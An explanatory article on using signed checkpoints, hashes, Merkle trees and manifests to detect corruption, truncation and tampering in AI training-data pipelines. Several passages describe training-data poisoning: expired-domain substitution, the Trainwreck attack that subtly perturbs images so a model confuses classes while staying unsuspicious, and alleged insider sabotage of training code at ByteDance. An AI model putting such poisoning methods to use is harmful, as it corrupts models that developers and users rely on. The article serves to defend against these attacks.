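# Signed checkpoints in AI data pipelines: detecting corruption and tampering

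## How data moves through an AI pipeline and how it gets damaged

An AI data pipeline is a series of programs that turns raw material, such as web pages, images or licensed books, into the data a model trains or runs on. Each program reads what an earlier one wrote, changes it and writes the result for the next. A signed checkpoint is a digitally signed statement from one of these programs that identifies exactly which data it output. The next program can detect later changes or losses by comparing the data it receives with the statement. In machine learning, "checkpoint" more often means a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned, but a signed checkpoint here describes the data in the pipeline.

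Engineers want such statements because damaged data seldom stop a program. A training run that receives only 98% of its dataset, or a dataset with some labels swapped, still finishes and produces a model. The engineers may not notice until much later that the model is worse than they expected, and by then there are many other possible causes to check, from the learning rate to the hardware.

### An example pipeline

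A company training a language model on text might run a collector that downloads web pages and outputs 10,000,000 records, one per page, in 1,000 files called shards. Splitting the dataset into shards lets many machines work on it at once. A filter then removes 1,800,000 records, mostly duplicates and spam, leaving 8,200,000. A merge adds 2,000,000 records licensed from publishers, bringing the total to 10,200,000. A tokeniser converts the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Finally, a trainer reads the tokens in batches and adjusts the model's weights.

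This is a small data-processing graph whose nodes are the steps and whose edges are the transfers of data between them. Because the merge has two inputs, the pipeline is a graph rather than a simple chain, and real pipelines have many more such junctions. The data usually also sit in storage between steps. For example, the filter may write its shards to a disk that several teams can access, and the merge may read them three weeks later.

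The record count changes twice in this pipeline, and both changes are correct, so the count alone is a poor way to detect lost records. If the merge accidentally dropped 100,000 records, its output would still hold 10,100,000, more than the collector produced, and someone would have to know the expected count to notice the loss.

### Kinds and places of damage

Accidental corruption occurs when, for example, a failing disk or faulty processor flips bits. Truncation removes the end of a file, dataset or stream, by accident or on purpose. If the filter reads only the first 990 shards, roughly 100,000 records are missing, but every record it did read is intact, so inspecting individual records will not reveal the loss. In deliberate modification, a person alters the content and can choose a change that passes the tests the victim usually runs.

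Any of this can happen before collection, inside a node, in storage or in transfer. Damage before collection occurs at the source. For example, some public datasets point to files by web address, and anyone who acquires an expired domain can put other content at that address. The collector then downloads the substitute without any error. Carlini and colleagues discovered this form of poisoning, and Gan and Ghodsi (2025) describe it in *Sentry*, their paper on a system that verifies datasets and models as they load.

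A node can also damage data by computing a wrong result while appearing to run normally. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from Facebook's data infrastructure. Before decompressing each stored file, a pipeline calculated the file's size so that it could skip empty files. On one machine, core 59 of the processor returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, where the right answer is 156, although it correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. When this fault gave a non-empty file a size of 0, the program left the file out of the output. Files went missing from the database and the application that needed them failed, but the faulty machine's system logs showed no errors. Facebook's tests across hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of processors with similar silent errors.

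*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) defines silent data corruption as hardware giving wrong results without any sign to the user. In its experiments, which trained language models on machines flagged as unhealthy in a production fleet, wrong values were rare but could be off by large factors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) collects reports from large developers. Google reported disruptions from such faults to its Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and Meta counted six in a 54-day training run.

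The usual hardware defence, error-correcting memory, stores extra bits alongside the data. Its most common form repairs one flipped bit and detects two. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, it does not catch three or more flipped bits, errors during a computation, or errors on unprotected communication links. They also injected faults into the arithmetic of small models during training, at rates well above those of real systems. Most of these faults barely changed the model's measured performance, but in every run the weights drifted away from those of the same model trained without faults. A developer who looks only at the performance curve would therefore miss much of the damage.

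Data can also be lost by accident when a job writes it to storage. *Characterizing and Fixing Silent Data Loss in Spark-on-AWS-Lambda with Open Table Formats* (Gandla, 2026) examines jobs on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that kills any job after 15 minutes without warning. To write to the table formats in the study, a job first writes the new data files and then updates the metadata, which list the files that belong to the table. If the job stops between these steps, the new files stay in storage but the metadata don't list them, so anyone who reads the table gets the old version. The row count is also unchanged, so a simple count check passes and the next pipeline step works on stale data.

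Gandla killed 480 unprotected jobs and recorded silent loss in every one. The 100% rate is partly a result of the test's design, since Gandla timed the kills to fall in this gap and counted every killed, unprotected job as a loss. The gap lasted about 3.5 seconds for a table of 22,000 rows in a local simulation of Amazon's cloud. Gandla estimates that a job that regularly finishes within ten seconds of the time limit has about a 35% chance of silent loss each time it exceeds the limit.

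People damage stored data as well. In September 2024 an engineer at a Beijing company used administrator rights to run a forced-deletion command on a server cluster that his department had told him to vacate, then left work. Maintenance staff stopped the command 17 hours later. By then it had deleted 89 terabytes, including training material that the company's AI games department had built up over years, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed. The loss was too large to stay hidden, but a job reading from the cluster during those 17 hours might simply have found fewer files than the day before.

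A careful attacker would keep the number of files the same. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) describes an experimental attack of this kind. The attacker copies a set of training images, alters them at home and replaces the originals with the altered versions. The total number of images and the number in each class stay the same, and no pixel changes by more than 8/255 of its range, which is very hard to see. The changes push each attacked class towards the class it most resembles, so a model trained on the images confuses the two. The attacker also chooses what share of the images to alter. Altering a modest share makes the model too poor to use but not so poor as to suggest sabotage, so its owners will probably blame their own training choices.

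During transfer, a dropped connection can leave only part of a file, or an attacker who controls part of the route can substitute another file. A dataset typically travels from its provider to a hub, which is a public site that hosts datasets for others, and then from the hub to the user. Gan and Ghodsi consider substitution at both steps, as well as an attacker who has taken over the hub itself.

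### The ByteDance case

The best-known case of insider sabotage in machine learning took place in 2024 at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and its details are still disputed. Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* gives the company's account. ByteDance says an intern who was unhappy with how resources were allocated tampered with code between June and July 2024 and disrupted model training in one research project. The company dismissed him in August, later sued him for 8 million yuan, and called online claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars grossly exaggerated.

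iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) describes a document in which former colleagues say the interference lasted about four months and affected two projects. On 30 July 2024, team members investigating a failing job found altered data-loading code on one machine. The former intern admits that he stalled or stopped a colleague's jobs about five times in ten days, but denies some of the wider allegations. A court of first instance ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

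According to the colleagues' account in Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), somebody also altered stored training features, which are numerical representations of text that one project had computed in advance. The researcher using them at first suspected a fault in the file system. The account gives only one side, but if it is right, a deliberate modification was mistaken for an accident for weeks, and comparing the stored features with a trustworthy record of the originals would have exposed it. That comparison would not have detected problems in the data-loading code, which can scramble or skip records after the files have passed every check.

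### What a check value can detect

Suppose the merge step writes a shard to storage with a short check value beside it, and the tokeniser reads both later. Four kinds of check value are in common use, and all of them detect most accidental corruption. They differ in how well they protect against an attacker who can rewrite both the shard and its check value, which is normally possible when the two are in the same folder.

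| Check value | Secret needed to make it | Attacker rewrites the data only | Attacker rewrites data and check value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | None | Can go undetected | Undetected |
| Cryptographic hash | None | Detected | Undetected |
| Message authentication code | Key that maker and checker share | Detected | Detected, unless the attacker has the shared key |
| Digital signature | Private key that only the signer holds | Detected | Detected, unless the attacker has the private key |

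A checksum is a small number that a program calculates from the data using simple arithmetic. The simplest kind adds up the bytes, so it can't detect when two bytes have been swapped. Better ones, such as the widely used CRC-32, miss random damage only about once in four billion cases. But CRC-32 doesn't protect against deliberate tampering, because anyone who edits a shard can adjust four more bytes to keep the checksum the same.

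A cryptographic hash function closes that route. It too turns data of any length into a short output of fixed length, the digest, but its design makes it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same digest. NIST's *Special Publication 800-175B*, a guide to cryptography from the US standards institute, sets out the procedure:

1. Compute a digest H1 from the data M1, and store or send the two together.
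2. On receipt, compute a digest H2 from the data M2 that arrived, using the same function.
3. Compare H1 with H2. If they are equal, assume that the data have not changed.

The assumption in the last step holds only if H1 is still the original. An attacker with write access to the folder can change the shard, run the same public function on it and overwrite H1 with the result. The tokeniser's comparison then succeeds, because computing a digest requires no secret. A bare digest therefore protects a shard only if the tokeniser gets it from somewhere the attacker cannot write to. Under that condition it works well, even against an attack as hard to notice as Trainwreck, for which Zahálka names hashing, together with spare copies of the data, as a reliable defence.

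A message authentication code mixes a secret key into the calculation. The standard method, HMAC, does this with a hash function. An attacker who lacks the key cannot compute the code for an altered shard. But the tokeniser needs the same key to check the code as the merge needed to make it. An intruder in the tokeniser can therefore produce valid codes for altered data, and an outsider cannot tell from a code which of the two made it. A separate key for each pair of parties limits the damage, but the number of keys grows quickly. NIST counts six keys for four parties and 499,500 for a thousand. The five steps of the example pipeline would need ten if each might have to check any other.

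A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and publishes the public key, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The merge step signs the digest of its shard with its private key, so the signature stays the same size however large the shard is. The tokeniser, the trainer or an auditor two years later can verify the signature with the public key but can't use that key to forge one. If an attacker without the private key rewrites both the shard and the signature, verification fails.

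An attacker can still get around the signature by stealing the private key or by getting the tokeniser to accept the attacker's own public key as the merge's. Gan and Ghodsi rule out both by assuming that signers and users have secure machines and that a secure system exists for tying public keys to identities. An attacker can also replace a shard with an older version and that version's original signature, or delete a shard and its signature together, which leaves the tokeniser with nothing to verify. A signature on a single file doesn't protect against either the replacement or the deletion.

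### Two senses of data integrity

"Data integrity" can mean either of two things, and a definition in government guidance includes both. The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting AI data, in May 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* recommends hashes and signatures among other measures, and a footnote quotes the definition from a lexicon of the US intelligence community.

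The definition's first sentence broadly describes integrity as the degree to which data can be trusted, given where they came from, what has happened to them since, and whether they obey the rules about their relationship with other data. The second sentence applies only to data on the move, which have integrity to the extent that they have "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly" by any person, program or device.

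Signed checkpoints meet the narrow definition. The signature makes the claim "verifiably" true because the recipient can test it without trusting the storage system or the network. The word "unexpectedly" excludes even large changes that the company intended, such as the filter's removal of 1,800,000 records. A check can distinguish such a change from damage only if someone has stated what the filter should output. Because the definition is about movement, it covers storage and transfer between nodes but not what happened before collection or inside a node.

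Data can have integrity in the narrow sense but not in the broad one. Suppose the filter runs on a processor like the one at Facebook, skips some shards because it wrongly computes their size as zero, and then signs what remains. The merge receives exactly the data that the filter signed, and the signature is valid, but the dataset is missing the skipped shards. The signature would also be valid if a badly written rule made the filter throw out good pages and keep the spam. To trust the data in the broad sense, the company would also need evidence about the web pages themselves and about what the filter did to them.

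## What a signed checkpoint states and how it is verified

A node writes its signed checkpoint as a small file, separate from the shards, containing a description of the data and a signature over that description. The description identifies the exact contents of all 1,000 of the collector's shards by including the digest of the manifest, a separate file that lists every shard with its digest, size and record count. If anyone changes a shard, its digest no longer matches the one in the manifest, and if they also update the manifest, the manifest's own digest no longer matches the one in the checkpoint.

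### The fields of a checkpoint

The table goes through a checkpoint for the collector's output and shows how the filter, which reads the data next, can check each field.

| Field | Collector's value | How the filter can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset name and version | web-crawl, 2026-11-02 | Compare with the dataset it meant to read |
| Digests | Digest of the manifest, Merkle root | Recompute from the data |
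| Sizes and record counts | 1,000 shards, 10,000,000 records | Recount |
| Node | collector | Compare with the owner of the signing key |
| Code version | 9f3a | Cannot check it from the data |
| Input digests | None, as the collector is the first node | Compare with the previous node's checkpoint |
| Time | 18:40 UTC on 2 November 2026 | Cannot check it from the data |
| Signer | Not written in the statement | Find out whose public key verifies the signature |

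The filter can check some of these fields against the data, but it has to accept the code version and the time as the signer states them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper on signed AI models from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, separates claims in a similar way. An integrity claim ties a digest to a signer's identity. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the artifact, and a property claim can add anything else, such as a test score.

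Anyone who has the data can confirm an integrity claim by hashing it. For the other kinds of claim, the signature proves only who made them. If the collector signs "code version 9f3a" but ran something else, the signature is still valid. The signature does give the filter's owner a record of who was wrong, and CoSAI suggests that recipients who discover a false claim should reduce their trust in its signer.

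### An example for the collector's output

Existing signing tools for AI models mostly build on in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. `_type` identifies the version of the format, `subject` identifies the data by digest, `predicateType` identifies how to read the remaining information, and `predicate` contains that information. The collector's statement could look like this, with shortened digests and type identifiers:

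```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "manifest.json",
      "digest": { "sha256": "7c1e...04b2" }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "data-checkpoint v1",
  "predicate": {
    "dataset": "web-crawl",
    "version": "2026-11-02",
    "merkleRoot": "e05d...91aa",
    "shards": 1000,
    "records": 10000000,
    "bytes": 51200000000,
    "node": "collector",
    "codeVersion": "9f3a",
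    "inputs": [],
    "time": "2026-11-02T18:40:00Z"
  }
}
```

The fields inside `predicate` are an illustration and not a published standard. The statement then goes into an envelope, which adds the signature. *DSSE Envelope* (2024) sets out the form that in-toto-based tools commonly use, where DSSE stands for Dead Simple Signing Envelope:

```
{
  "payload": "<the statement, in Base64>",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
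  "signatures": [
    {
      "keyid": "collector-2026",
      "sig": "<the signature, in Base64>"
    }
  ]
}
```

Base64 represents any bytes as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. A signature covers exact bytes, but two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or field order. Encoding the statement in Base64 lets the filter recover exactly the bytes that the collector signed.

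In-toto matches subjects purely by digest, so renaming the manifest doesn't affect the match, and a verifier has to compare names separately if they matter. Under in-toto's parsing rules, software also ignores predicate fields it doesn't recognise unless a format specifies otherwise. A general-purpose verifier can therefore accept the collector's checkpoint without checking the record count. The signature protects the count from alteration, but someone still has to write the code that counts the records and compares the result with the signed number.

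A checkpoint can also list every file as a subject instead of pointing to a manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing format does this, with one signature over the whole list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists datasets among the things the format can cover, along with weights, configuration files and tokenisers. For 1,000 shards, the list would be only about 100 kilobytes. Signing datasets this way is newer than signing models, though. When Google and its partners released the first stable version of the signing library in April 2025, extending the approach to datasets was still a future goal.

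CoSAI recommends one signature over the whole collection because separate signatures complicate verification and can let the files become inconsistent with each other. If the collector signed each shard separately, someone could assemble a dataset from the shards of three different crawls, and every signature in it would be valid.

### Signing and verifying, step by step

The collector produces its checkpoint in five steps:

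1. While it writes each shard, it computes the shard's digest with SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 32-byte output, and counts the bytes and records.
2. It writes the manifest, with one entry per shard in a fixed order, and computes the manifest's digest and the Merkle root.
3. It fills in the statement and converts it to bytes.
4. It puts a short header with the payload type and the lengths in front of those bytes, and signs the result with its private key.
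5. It stores the envelope next to the data.

The filter then verifies the checkpoint before it processes anything:

1. It decodes the envelope, and stops if that fails.
2. It takes the collector's public key from its own configuration.
3. It rebuilds the header and verifies the signature with that key.
4. It rejects any payload type that it doesn't support, and otherwise reads the statement from the bytes it has just verified.
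5. It compares the dataset name, version and node with the ones it expected.
6. It hashes the manifest and compares the result with the digest in the statement.
7. It hashes every shard, counts its bytes and records, and compares the results with the manifest.

The steps that deal with the envelope follow *DSSE Protocol* (2024), which adds two warnings. One is that the signature doesn't cover `keyid`, so anyone can change it. The filter may use `keyid` to decide which of its trusted keys to try first, but not to decide which keys to trust. Otherwise, an attacker could sign altered data with their own key.

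The other warning is that a program must not verify an envelope and then read the envelope again to extract the statement. An attacker could write an envelope with two `payload` fields, one genuine and one false. If the verifying code uses the first field and the extracting code uses the second, the program verifies the genuine statement but acts on the false one.

The signing key must also belong to the node named in the statement, so the filter needs a rule that only the collector's key may sign for the collector. If the filter accepted a checkpoint signed with any of the pipeline's five node keys, an intruder in the tokeniser could sign a statement with "collector" in its `node` field, and step 3 would succeed.

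### The Merkle root over 1,000 shards

Verifying all 1,000 shards requires reading the whole dataset. A training machine that needs only shard 417 can avoid this with the Merkle root, a single digest that depends on every entry in the manifest. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define a suitable tree for public logs of website certificates, and the same definition works for shards. Writing ‖ for joining two strings of bytes, the tree has two kinds of digest:

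- leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ manifest entry)
- inner node = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left digest ‖ right digest)

The tree splits a list of n entries at the largest power of two smaller than n, then splits each part by the same rule until single entries remain. For 1,000 entries, the first split puts 512 on the left and 488 on the right. The left part then splits into equal halves down to single entries, and the right part splits into 256 and 232. The number of entries alone determines the tree's shape, so two programs that follow the rule always compute the same root from the same manifest.

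To check shard 417, the machine needs the shard, its manifest entry, the signed root and ten other digests. It hashes the shard, compares the result with the entry and computes the entry's leaf digest. It then combines the leaf digest with that of the neighbouring entry to get a digest of the pair, and combines that with the neighbouring pair's digest to get a digest of four entries. Each combination doubles the number of entries covered, so nine combinations give the digest of the first 512. The tenth supplied digest covers the other 488, and combining the two gives a root. If it matches the signed root, the entry belongs to the dataset that the collector signed.

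The proof for each of the first 992 shards contains ten digests of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes in total. The last eight shards lie on a shorter branch, so their proofs contain only eight digests each, or 256 bytes. Doubling the number of shards adds one digest to the longest proof.

With only 1,000 shards, the saving is small because the whole manifest is only about 100 kilobytes. The tree is more useful if the collector wants each record to be checkable on its own. The digests of 10,000,000 records take up 320 megabytes, while a proof for any one record needs at most 24 digests, or 768 bytes.

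#### Why leaves and inner nodes are hashed differently

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 at the start of the two formulas stop an attacker from passing off an inner node as data. Without them, the root would be the SHA-256 digest of 64 bytes, which are the digests of the left and right halves. An attacker could then present those 64 bytes as a single-entry dataset with the same root as the real 1,000-entry dataset, without having to break the hash function. With the extra bytes, the input for a leaf always differs from the input for an inner node, so the attacker would need to find two different inputs with the same digest.

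The damage would depend on what the leaves contain. A manifest entry made of 64 random-looking bytes would probably crash the program reading it, but if the leaves are raw records, a trainer might accept the bytes as data. The signed shard count would also reveal the substitution if the verifier checks it.

#### Why the encoding must be unambiguous

A hash function takes a single string of bytes, so the boundaries between fields are lost unless the string encodes them. If the collector joined the shard name and record count in each entry without a separator, a shard named "part1" with 1200 records and a shard named "part11" with 200 records would both give "part11200", and so the same digest. An attacker could then replace one description with the other, and the signature would still be valid.

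The header in a DSSE signature avoids this by giving the length of each part before the part itself. For the collector's statement, the signed bytes begin with `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json`, where 28 is the length of the payload type, followed by the statement's length and the statement. No other pair of type and statement produces the same bytes. The type is included so that nobody can present a statement signed for one purpose as a different kind of document.

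A programming error can still undo this. OSV's *GHSA-jfc7-64v2-mr8c* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes one in the JavaScript library of Sigstore, a widely used set of open-source signing tools. When the library converted the payload type to bytes, it kept only the low byte of each character, so "t" (0x74) and "Ŵ" (0x0174) both became 0x74. An attacker could replace every character of the type this way and the signature would still verify. The statement itself stayed protected, and a verifier that compared the type with the exact string it expected would have rejected the altered envelope. OSV rates the flaw as moderate, and version 3.2.1 fixes it.

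### What must go wrong for altered data to pass

Suppose the collector hashed one version of shard 417, the filter used another, and every check passed. An investigator can use four steps to narrow down the possible causes.

1. Either the filter carried out every check, on the data it used and with the collector's real public key, or it did not. If it did not, it trusted the wrong key or skipped a check.
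2. If it carried out every check, the signature was valid under the collector's key. Either somebody made that signature with the collector's private key, or somebody forged it without the key.
3. If the private key made the signature, either the collector signed this statement for this version of the dataset, or somebody misused the key.
4. If the collector signed it for this version, the statement contains digests that the collector computed from its own version of the shard. The filter computed the same digests from different data. Somewhere between the shard and the signed statement, two different inputs must have produced the same digest, which is a hash collision.

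Altered data can therefore pass only through a hash collision, a forged signature, a misused key, or a verifier that accepts the wrong key or skips a check. The fourth step depends on the precautions in the tree and the encoding, because without them two different datasets could produce the same digest even with no collision. It also depends on specifying which version the filter should accept. Otherwise the filter might accept last month's data with last month's genuine signature, and preventing that requires further measures.

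These possibilities are not nearly equally likely. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256, and finding one by trial would take about 2 to the power of 128 attempts. Collisions matter in a pipeline that collects web pages because outsiders write part of the data before anyone hashes it. An attacker who could construct two pages with the same digest could publish the harmless one, wait for the collector to sign it, and later replace it with the other. Making such pairs takes little computation with MD5, an older hash function.

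In-toto's format can also lead a verifier to rely on MD5. A subject may list digests from several hash functions, and a file matches the subject if any one digest matches. A collector that lists MD5 alongside SHA-256 to support old software weakens the check for every verifier that accepts both, so the filter should have its own list of acceptable functions.

How hard it is to forge a signature depends on the signature scheme, and schemes can fail. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that on 28 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a structural weakness in HAWK, a proposed scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The discovery cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest configuration by a factor of about 67 million, and the developers withdrew HAWK from NIST's standardisation process the next day. The weakness did not affect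 the three post-quantum standards that NIST finalised in 2024.

HAWK was only a candidate, so its failure is as much evidence that the selection process works as it is evidence of danger. But an auditor may need to verify a checkpoint ten years after the collector signed it, and the signature scheme could be broken in that time. A company would then have to re-sign its old checkpoints with a new scheme before forgery became practical. The DSSE format makes the switch fairly easy, since it doesn't prescribe a signature algorithm.

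Key misuse includes theft and knowingly signing false statements. Mathematics can't protect against either, so the defence depends on how the company stores, assigns and revokes its keys.

An ordinary software bug can make a verifier accept data it should reject. In March 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-31830* (2026) described such a bug in Sigstore's Ruby library. The library compared the digest of the data with the digest in the signed statement, but when they differed, the calling code ignored the failure and the user saw a successful verification. An attacker could therefore pair any data with any validly signed in-toto statement from the expected signer, and it would pass without any need to break the hash function or the signature scheme. OSV rates the flaw as high severity, and it affects all versions before 0.2.3.

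A company can catch bugs like this with a test that takes a correctly signed dataset, changes one byte and confirms that the verifier rejects it. The test should cover each field separately, because a verifier that detects a changed shard may miss a changed record count.

Whether a verifier trusts the wrong key depends partly on its configuration. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the library that implements the OpenSSF format, can sign with default settings, but to verify a signature the user must specify which key or identity to expect. There is no sensible default, because a verifier that accepted any valid signature would only establish that somebody had signed the data. The library also excludes files belonging to the version-control system Git by default, so the signature does not protect anything stored under those paths.

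### Corruption before signing and changes after checking

Verification checks whether the data the filter used matches the data that was hashed, which may already differ from what the collector meant to write. Suppose a separate signing job reads the finished shards back from disk an hour after the collector wrote them. If the disk damages a record during that hour, the job hashes the damaged shard and signs the result. Every later verification of the damaged shard succeeds. If somebody finds an undamaged copy, the filter will reject it because the checkpoint certifies the corrupted version.

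The collector can shorten this period by hashing the records in memory as it writes them, then reading the shard back from disk and comparing the hashes. CoSAI also advises producers to sign as early as possible, because a signature made when a model is published can't show whether an insider changed the model after training ended.

Early hashing still can't repair a record that a faulty processor corrupted before the hash function received it, as could happen on a machine like the one at Facebook. A fault during the hashing itself produces a wrong digest, so the filter rejects good data. This wastes time but is less harmful, because somebody notices the rejection.

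Data can also change after a successful check. Suppose the filter verifies all 1,000 shards on a shared disk at 9:00 and starts reading them at 9:20. Anyone with write access can replace a shard at 9:10, and the filter will process it without detecting the change. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The gap can be long for a trainer, which may read the same shards several times over a run that lasts weeks.

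The most direct remedy is to read a shard into memory once, then verify and use that copy. If the shard is too large for memory, the node can copy it to storage that no other program can write to and verify it there. CoSAI recommends that users of a model verify it right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory.

Sentry, the system by Gan and Ghodsi, checks data later still, as they enter the memory of the GPU, the processor that does the training. This is harder for datasets than for models, because trainers shuffle their data and a single batch can contain records from several providers. Sentry therefore attaches a digest to each data point. It detects any changes an attacker makes to files on the user's disk before loading, but not changes made to GPU memory afterwards. Sentry also has to hash very quickly to avoid slowing training.

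### Why checks belong at the nodes

Most pipelines already have checks on their network connections and disks, but they still need checks at the nodes. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain why with the example of a file sent from computer A to computer B. A's disk might return wrong data. Software on either computer might copy the data incorrectly, or a processor or memory chip might have a brief fault. The network might lose, change or repeat a packet, and either computer might crash partway through.

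A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats, so the file transfer program needs its own check for the rest. After storing the file, B reads it back from disk, computes a checksum and sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If they differ, the program tries again. This comparison catches damage from any cause, including network errors and causes that nobody thought of.

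The paper describes a case at MIT, where computers called gateways linked several local networks. Each connection between gateways had a checksum, and programmers who knew this assumed that their files were safe. But the checksums didn't cover data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million as it copied data between areas of memory. The checksum on the next connection was computed after the swap, so it didn't detect the error. An operating system's source files passed through this gateway repeatedly, and their owners had to compare them with old printouts to find and repair the damage.

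An AI pipeline has the same weakness in more places. Encrypted connections protect the filter's shards on the way to the disk and again when the merge reads them three weeks later, but not while they are stored on the disk or held in the memory of the machines that copy them. If the filter computes a digest of the shards and the merge checks it, that check covers storage and copying as well as transfer.

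Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to confirmations of delivery. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed each message that reached its destination computer, but this was of little use to the sending program, which needed confirmation that the receiving program had acted on the message. Similarly, a storage service's report of a successful upload doesn't establish that the stored shard is the one the filter was supposed to write, or that the merge will be able to read it.

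The argument applies only when both ends should have the same bytes. It doesn't fit the pipeline as a whole, because the web pages at one end and the trainer's tokens at the other have few bytes in common. The longest stretch over which the data should stay the same is from one node's output to the next node's input, so a digest comparison can work there.

Checks on the links still save time. Saltzer and colleagues point out that if a network often loses packets, a long file will almost never arrive complete, and a program that checks only at the end will keep starting again. The size of the unit that a node checks also affects how much data it must download again. If one in 1,000 shard transfers goes wrong, the chance that all 1,000 shards of a dataset arrive intact is about 37%. A merge with only one digest for the whole dataset would have to download everything between two and three times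 on average. With a digest for each shard, it can identify any damaged shard and download only that one again.

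## Detecting data that are missing, reordered or out of date

A missing shard is harder to detect than a damaged one because the merge has no file to hash. A program that verifies signatures usually checks only the files present, so if a shard has been deleted, the remaining files are genuine and pass. To detect the gap, the program needs a signed statement about the whole set, such as the number of shards, and it must stop if that statement is missing.

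The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which helps secure internet routing, consists of public repositories of signed files. These files record, among other things, which network may announce which internet addresses. Austein, Huston and colleagues explain in *Manifests for the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* that signatures reveal changes to these files but don't protect against someone removing a file or substituting an outdated one. Their standard therefore requires each authority to publish a signed manifest listing all the files it has issued in a directory.

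The table applies the same reasoning to the collector's 1,000 shards.

| What happens | What still passes | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| A shard loses its end | Intact records within the shard | The shard's digest or size |
| Somebody deletes the last 40 shards | Separate signatures on the other 960 | A signed manifest with the total count |
| Somebody removes the tail of a hash chain | Every remaining link | A signed record of the chain's length and last digest |
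| A stream stops early | Everything received so far | A signed end marker, or statements signed at regular intervals |
| Somebody duplicates or reorders shards | Separate signatures, and often the count | Signed sequence numbers or positions |
| Somebody delivers last month's complete dataset | Every signature, digest and count | Version numbers and expiry dates |
| Somebody deletes the checkpoint along with the data | Nothing remains to check | A list of expected datasets and a rule against unsigned data |

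### Shortened files and missing shards

A dropped connection might leave the filter with only the first 30 megabytes of shard 417, which should be 51.2 megabytes long. If the shard is a text file with one record per line, the filter can probably still read it, but will be missing about 4,100 records. Checking the shard against its digest in the manifest would reveal the loss. So would checking its size, which takes less computation. A signed size also helps against files that are too long. Clients of The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates, stop downloading once they reach the signed length, so an attacker can't fill their disks with an endless file.

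Suppose the collector signs each shard separately, and somebody deletes shards 961 to 1,000 together with their signatures. The filter verifies 960 genuine signatures and reads 9,600,000 records, missing the other 400,000. If it keeps the usual 82%, it outputs 7,872,000 records instead of 8,200,000, a difference that people could easily attribute to a slightly worse crawl.

A signed manifest prevents this because nobody can change the total from 1,000 to 960 without invalidating the signature. But the filter has to go through the manifest and look for each file in the folder. If it goes through the folder instead and looks up each file in the manifest, it finds 960 matches and no errors. Under the RPKI standard, the whole download counts as failed if a recipient can't obtain every file on the manifest, and in general the recipient must not use files that the manifest doesn't list.

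A Merkle proof for shard 417 shows that the shard belongs to the signed dataset, but not whether shard 961 is available. If a training machine asks the storage service for a list of shards and the list omits shard 961, the machine can verify every shard listed and train on 960 shards without an error. It should instead work out the list from the signed shard count. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), which deals with logs from small connected devices, similarly proposes storing each past root with its number of entries, so that a verifier can tell when a tree has too few.

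Sequence numbers are a partial alternative. If the collector includes each shard's number in the signed data, the filter can detect that shard 417 is missing when it receives 416 and 418. But if the last shard it receives is 960, it can't detect that 961 is missing. Writing "417 of 1,000" would solve this, but the total often isn't available until the collector has finished.

### Why a hash chain does not protect its own end

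Programs that write continuously often use a hash chain instead, in which each digest covers the one before it. With M(i) for the data in entry i and H for the hash function, the chain is:

- Y(0) = H(M(0))
- Y(i) = H(M(i) ‖ Y(i−1))

Altering, inserting, removing or swapping entries in the middle of a hash chain changes every later digest. However, removing entries from the end, such as the last 40, leaves a valid chain because no remaining digest depends on them.

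Most of the research on this weakness concerns system logs, where an intruder's traces tend to be in the most recent entries. The intruder in this work eventually takes over the machine that makes the log and steals its current key, and so is stronger than one who can only write to a shared disk. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Ma and Tsudik examined the leading designs and found that none resisted truncation.

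A scheme by Schneier and Kelsey adds a message authentication code to each link in a chain of log entries and changes the secret key after every entry. The machine computes the next key from the current one with a one-way function, then erases the current one. An intruder who steals key 1,001 therefore can't work back to key 960 or alter entry 960 undetected. Cryptographers call this forward security. But the intruder can still delete entries 961 to 1,000 along with their codes, because deletion doesn't require an old key. A trusted server holds the first key and can verify the remaining entries, but it can't determine how many there should be, since the logging machine contacts it only occasionally and events don't happen at a fixed rate.

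Ma and Tsudik's solution is to keep a single code for the whole log. Writing C(i) for the combined code after entry i, the machine computes:

- C(1) = MAC(key 1, entry 1)
- C(i) = H(C(i−1) ‖ MAC(key i, entry i))

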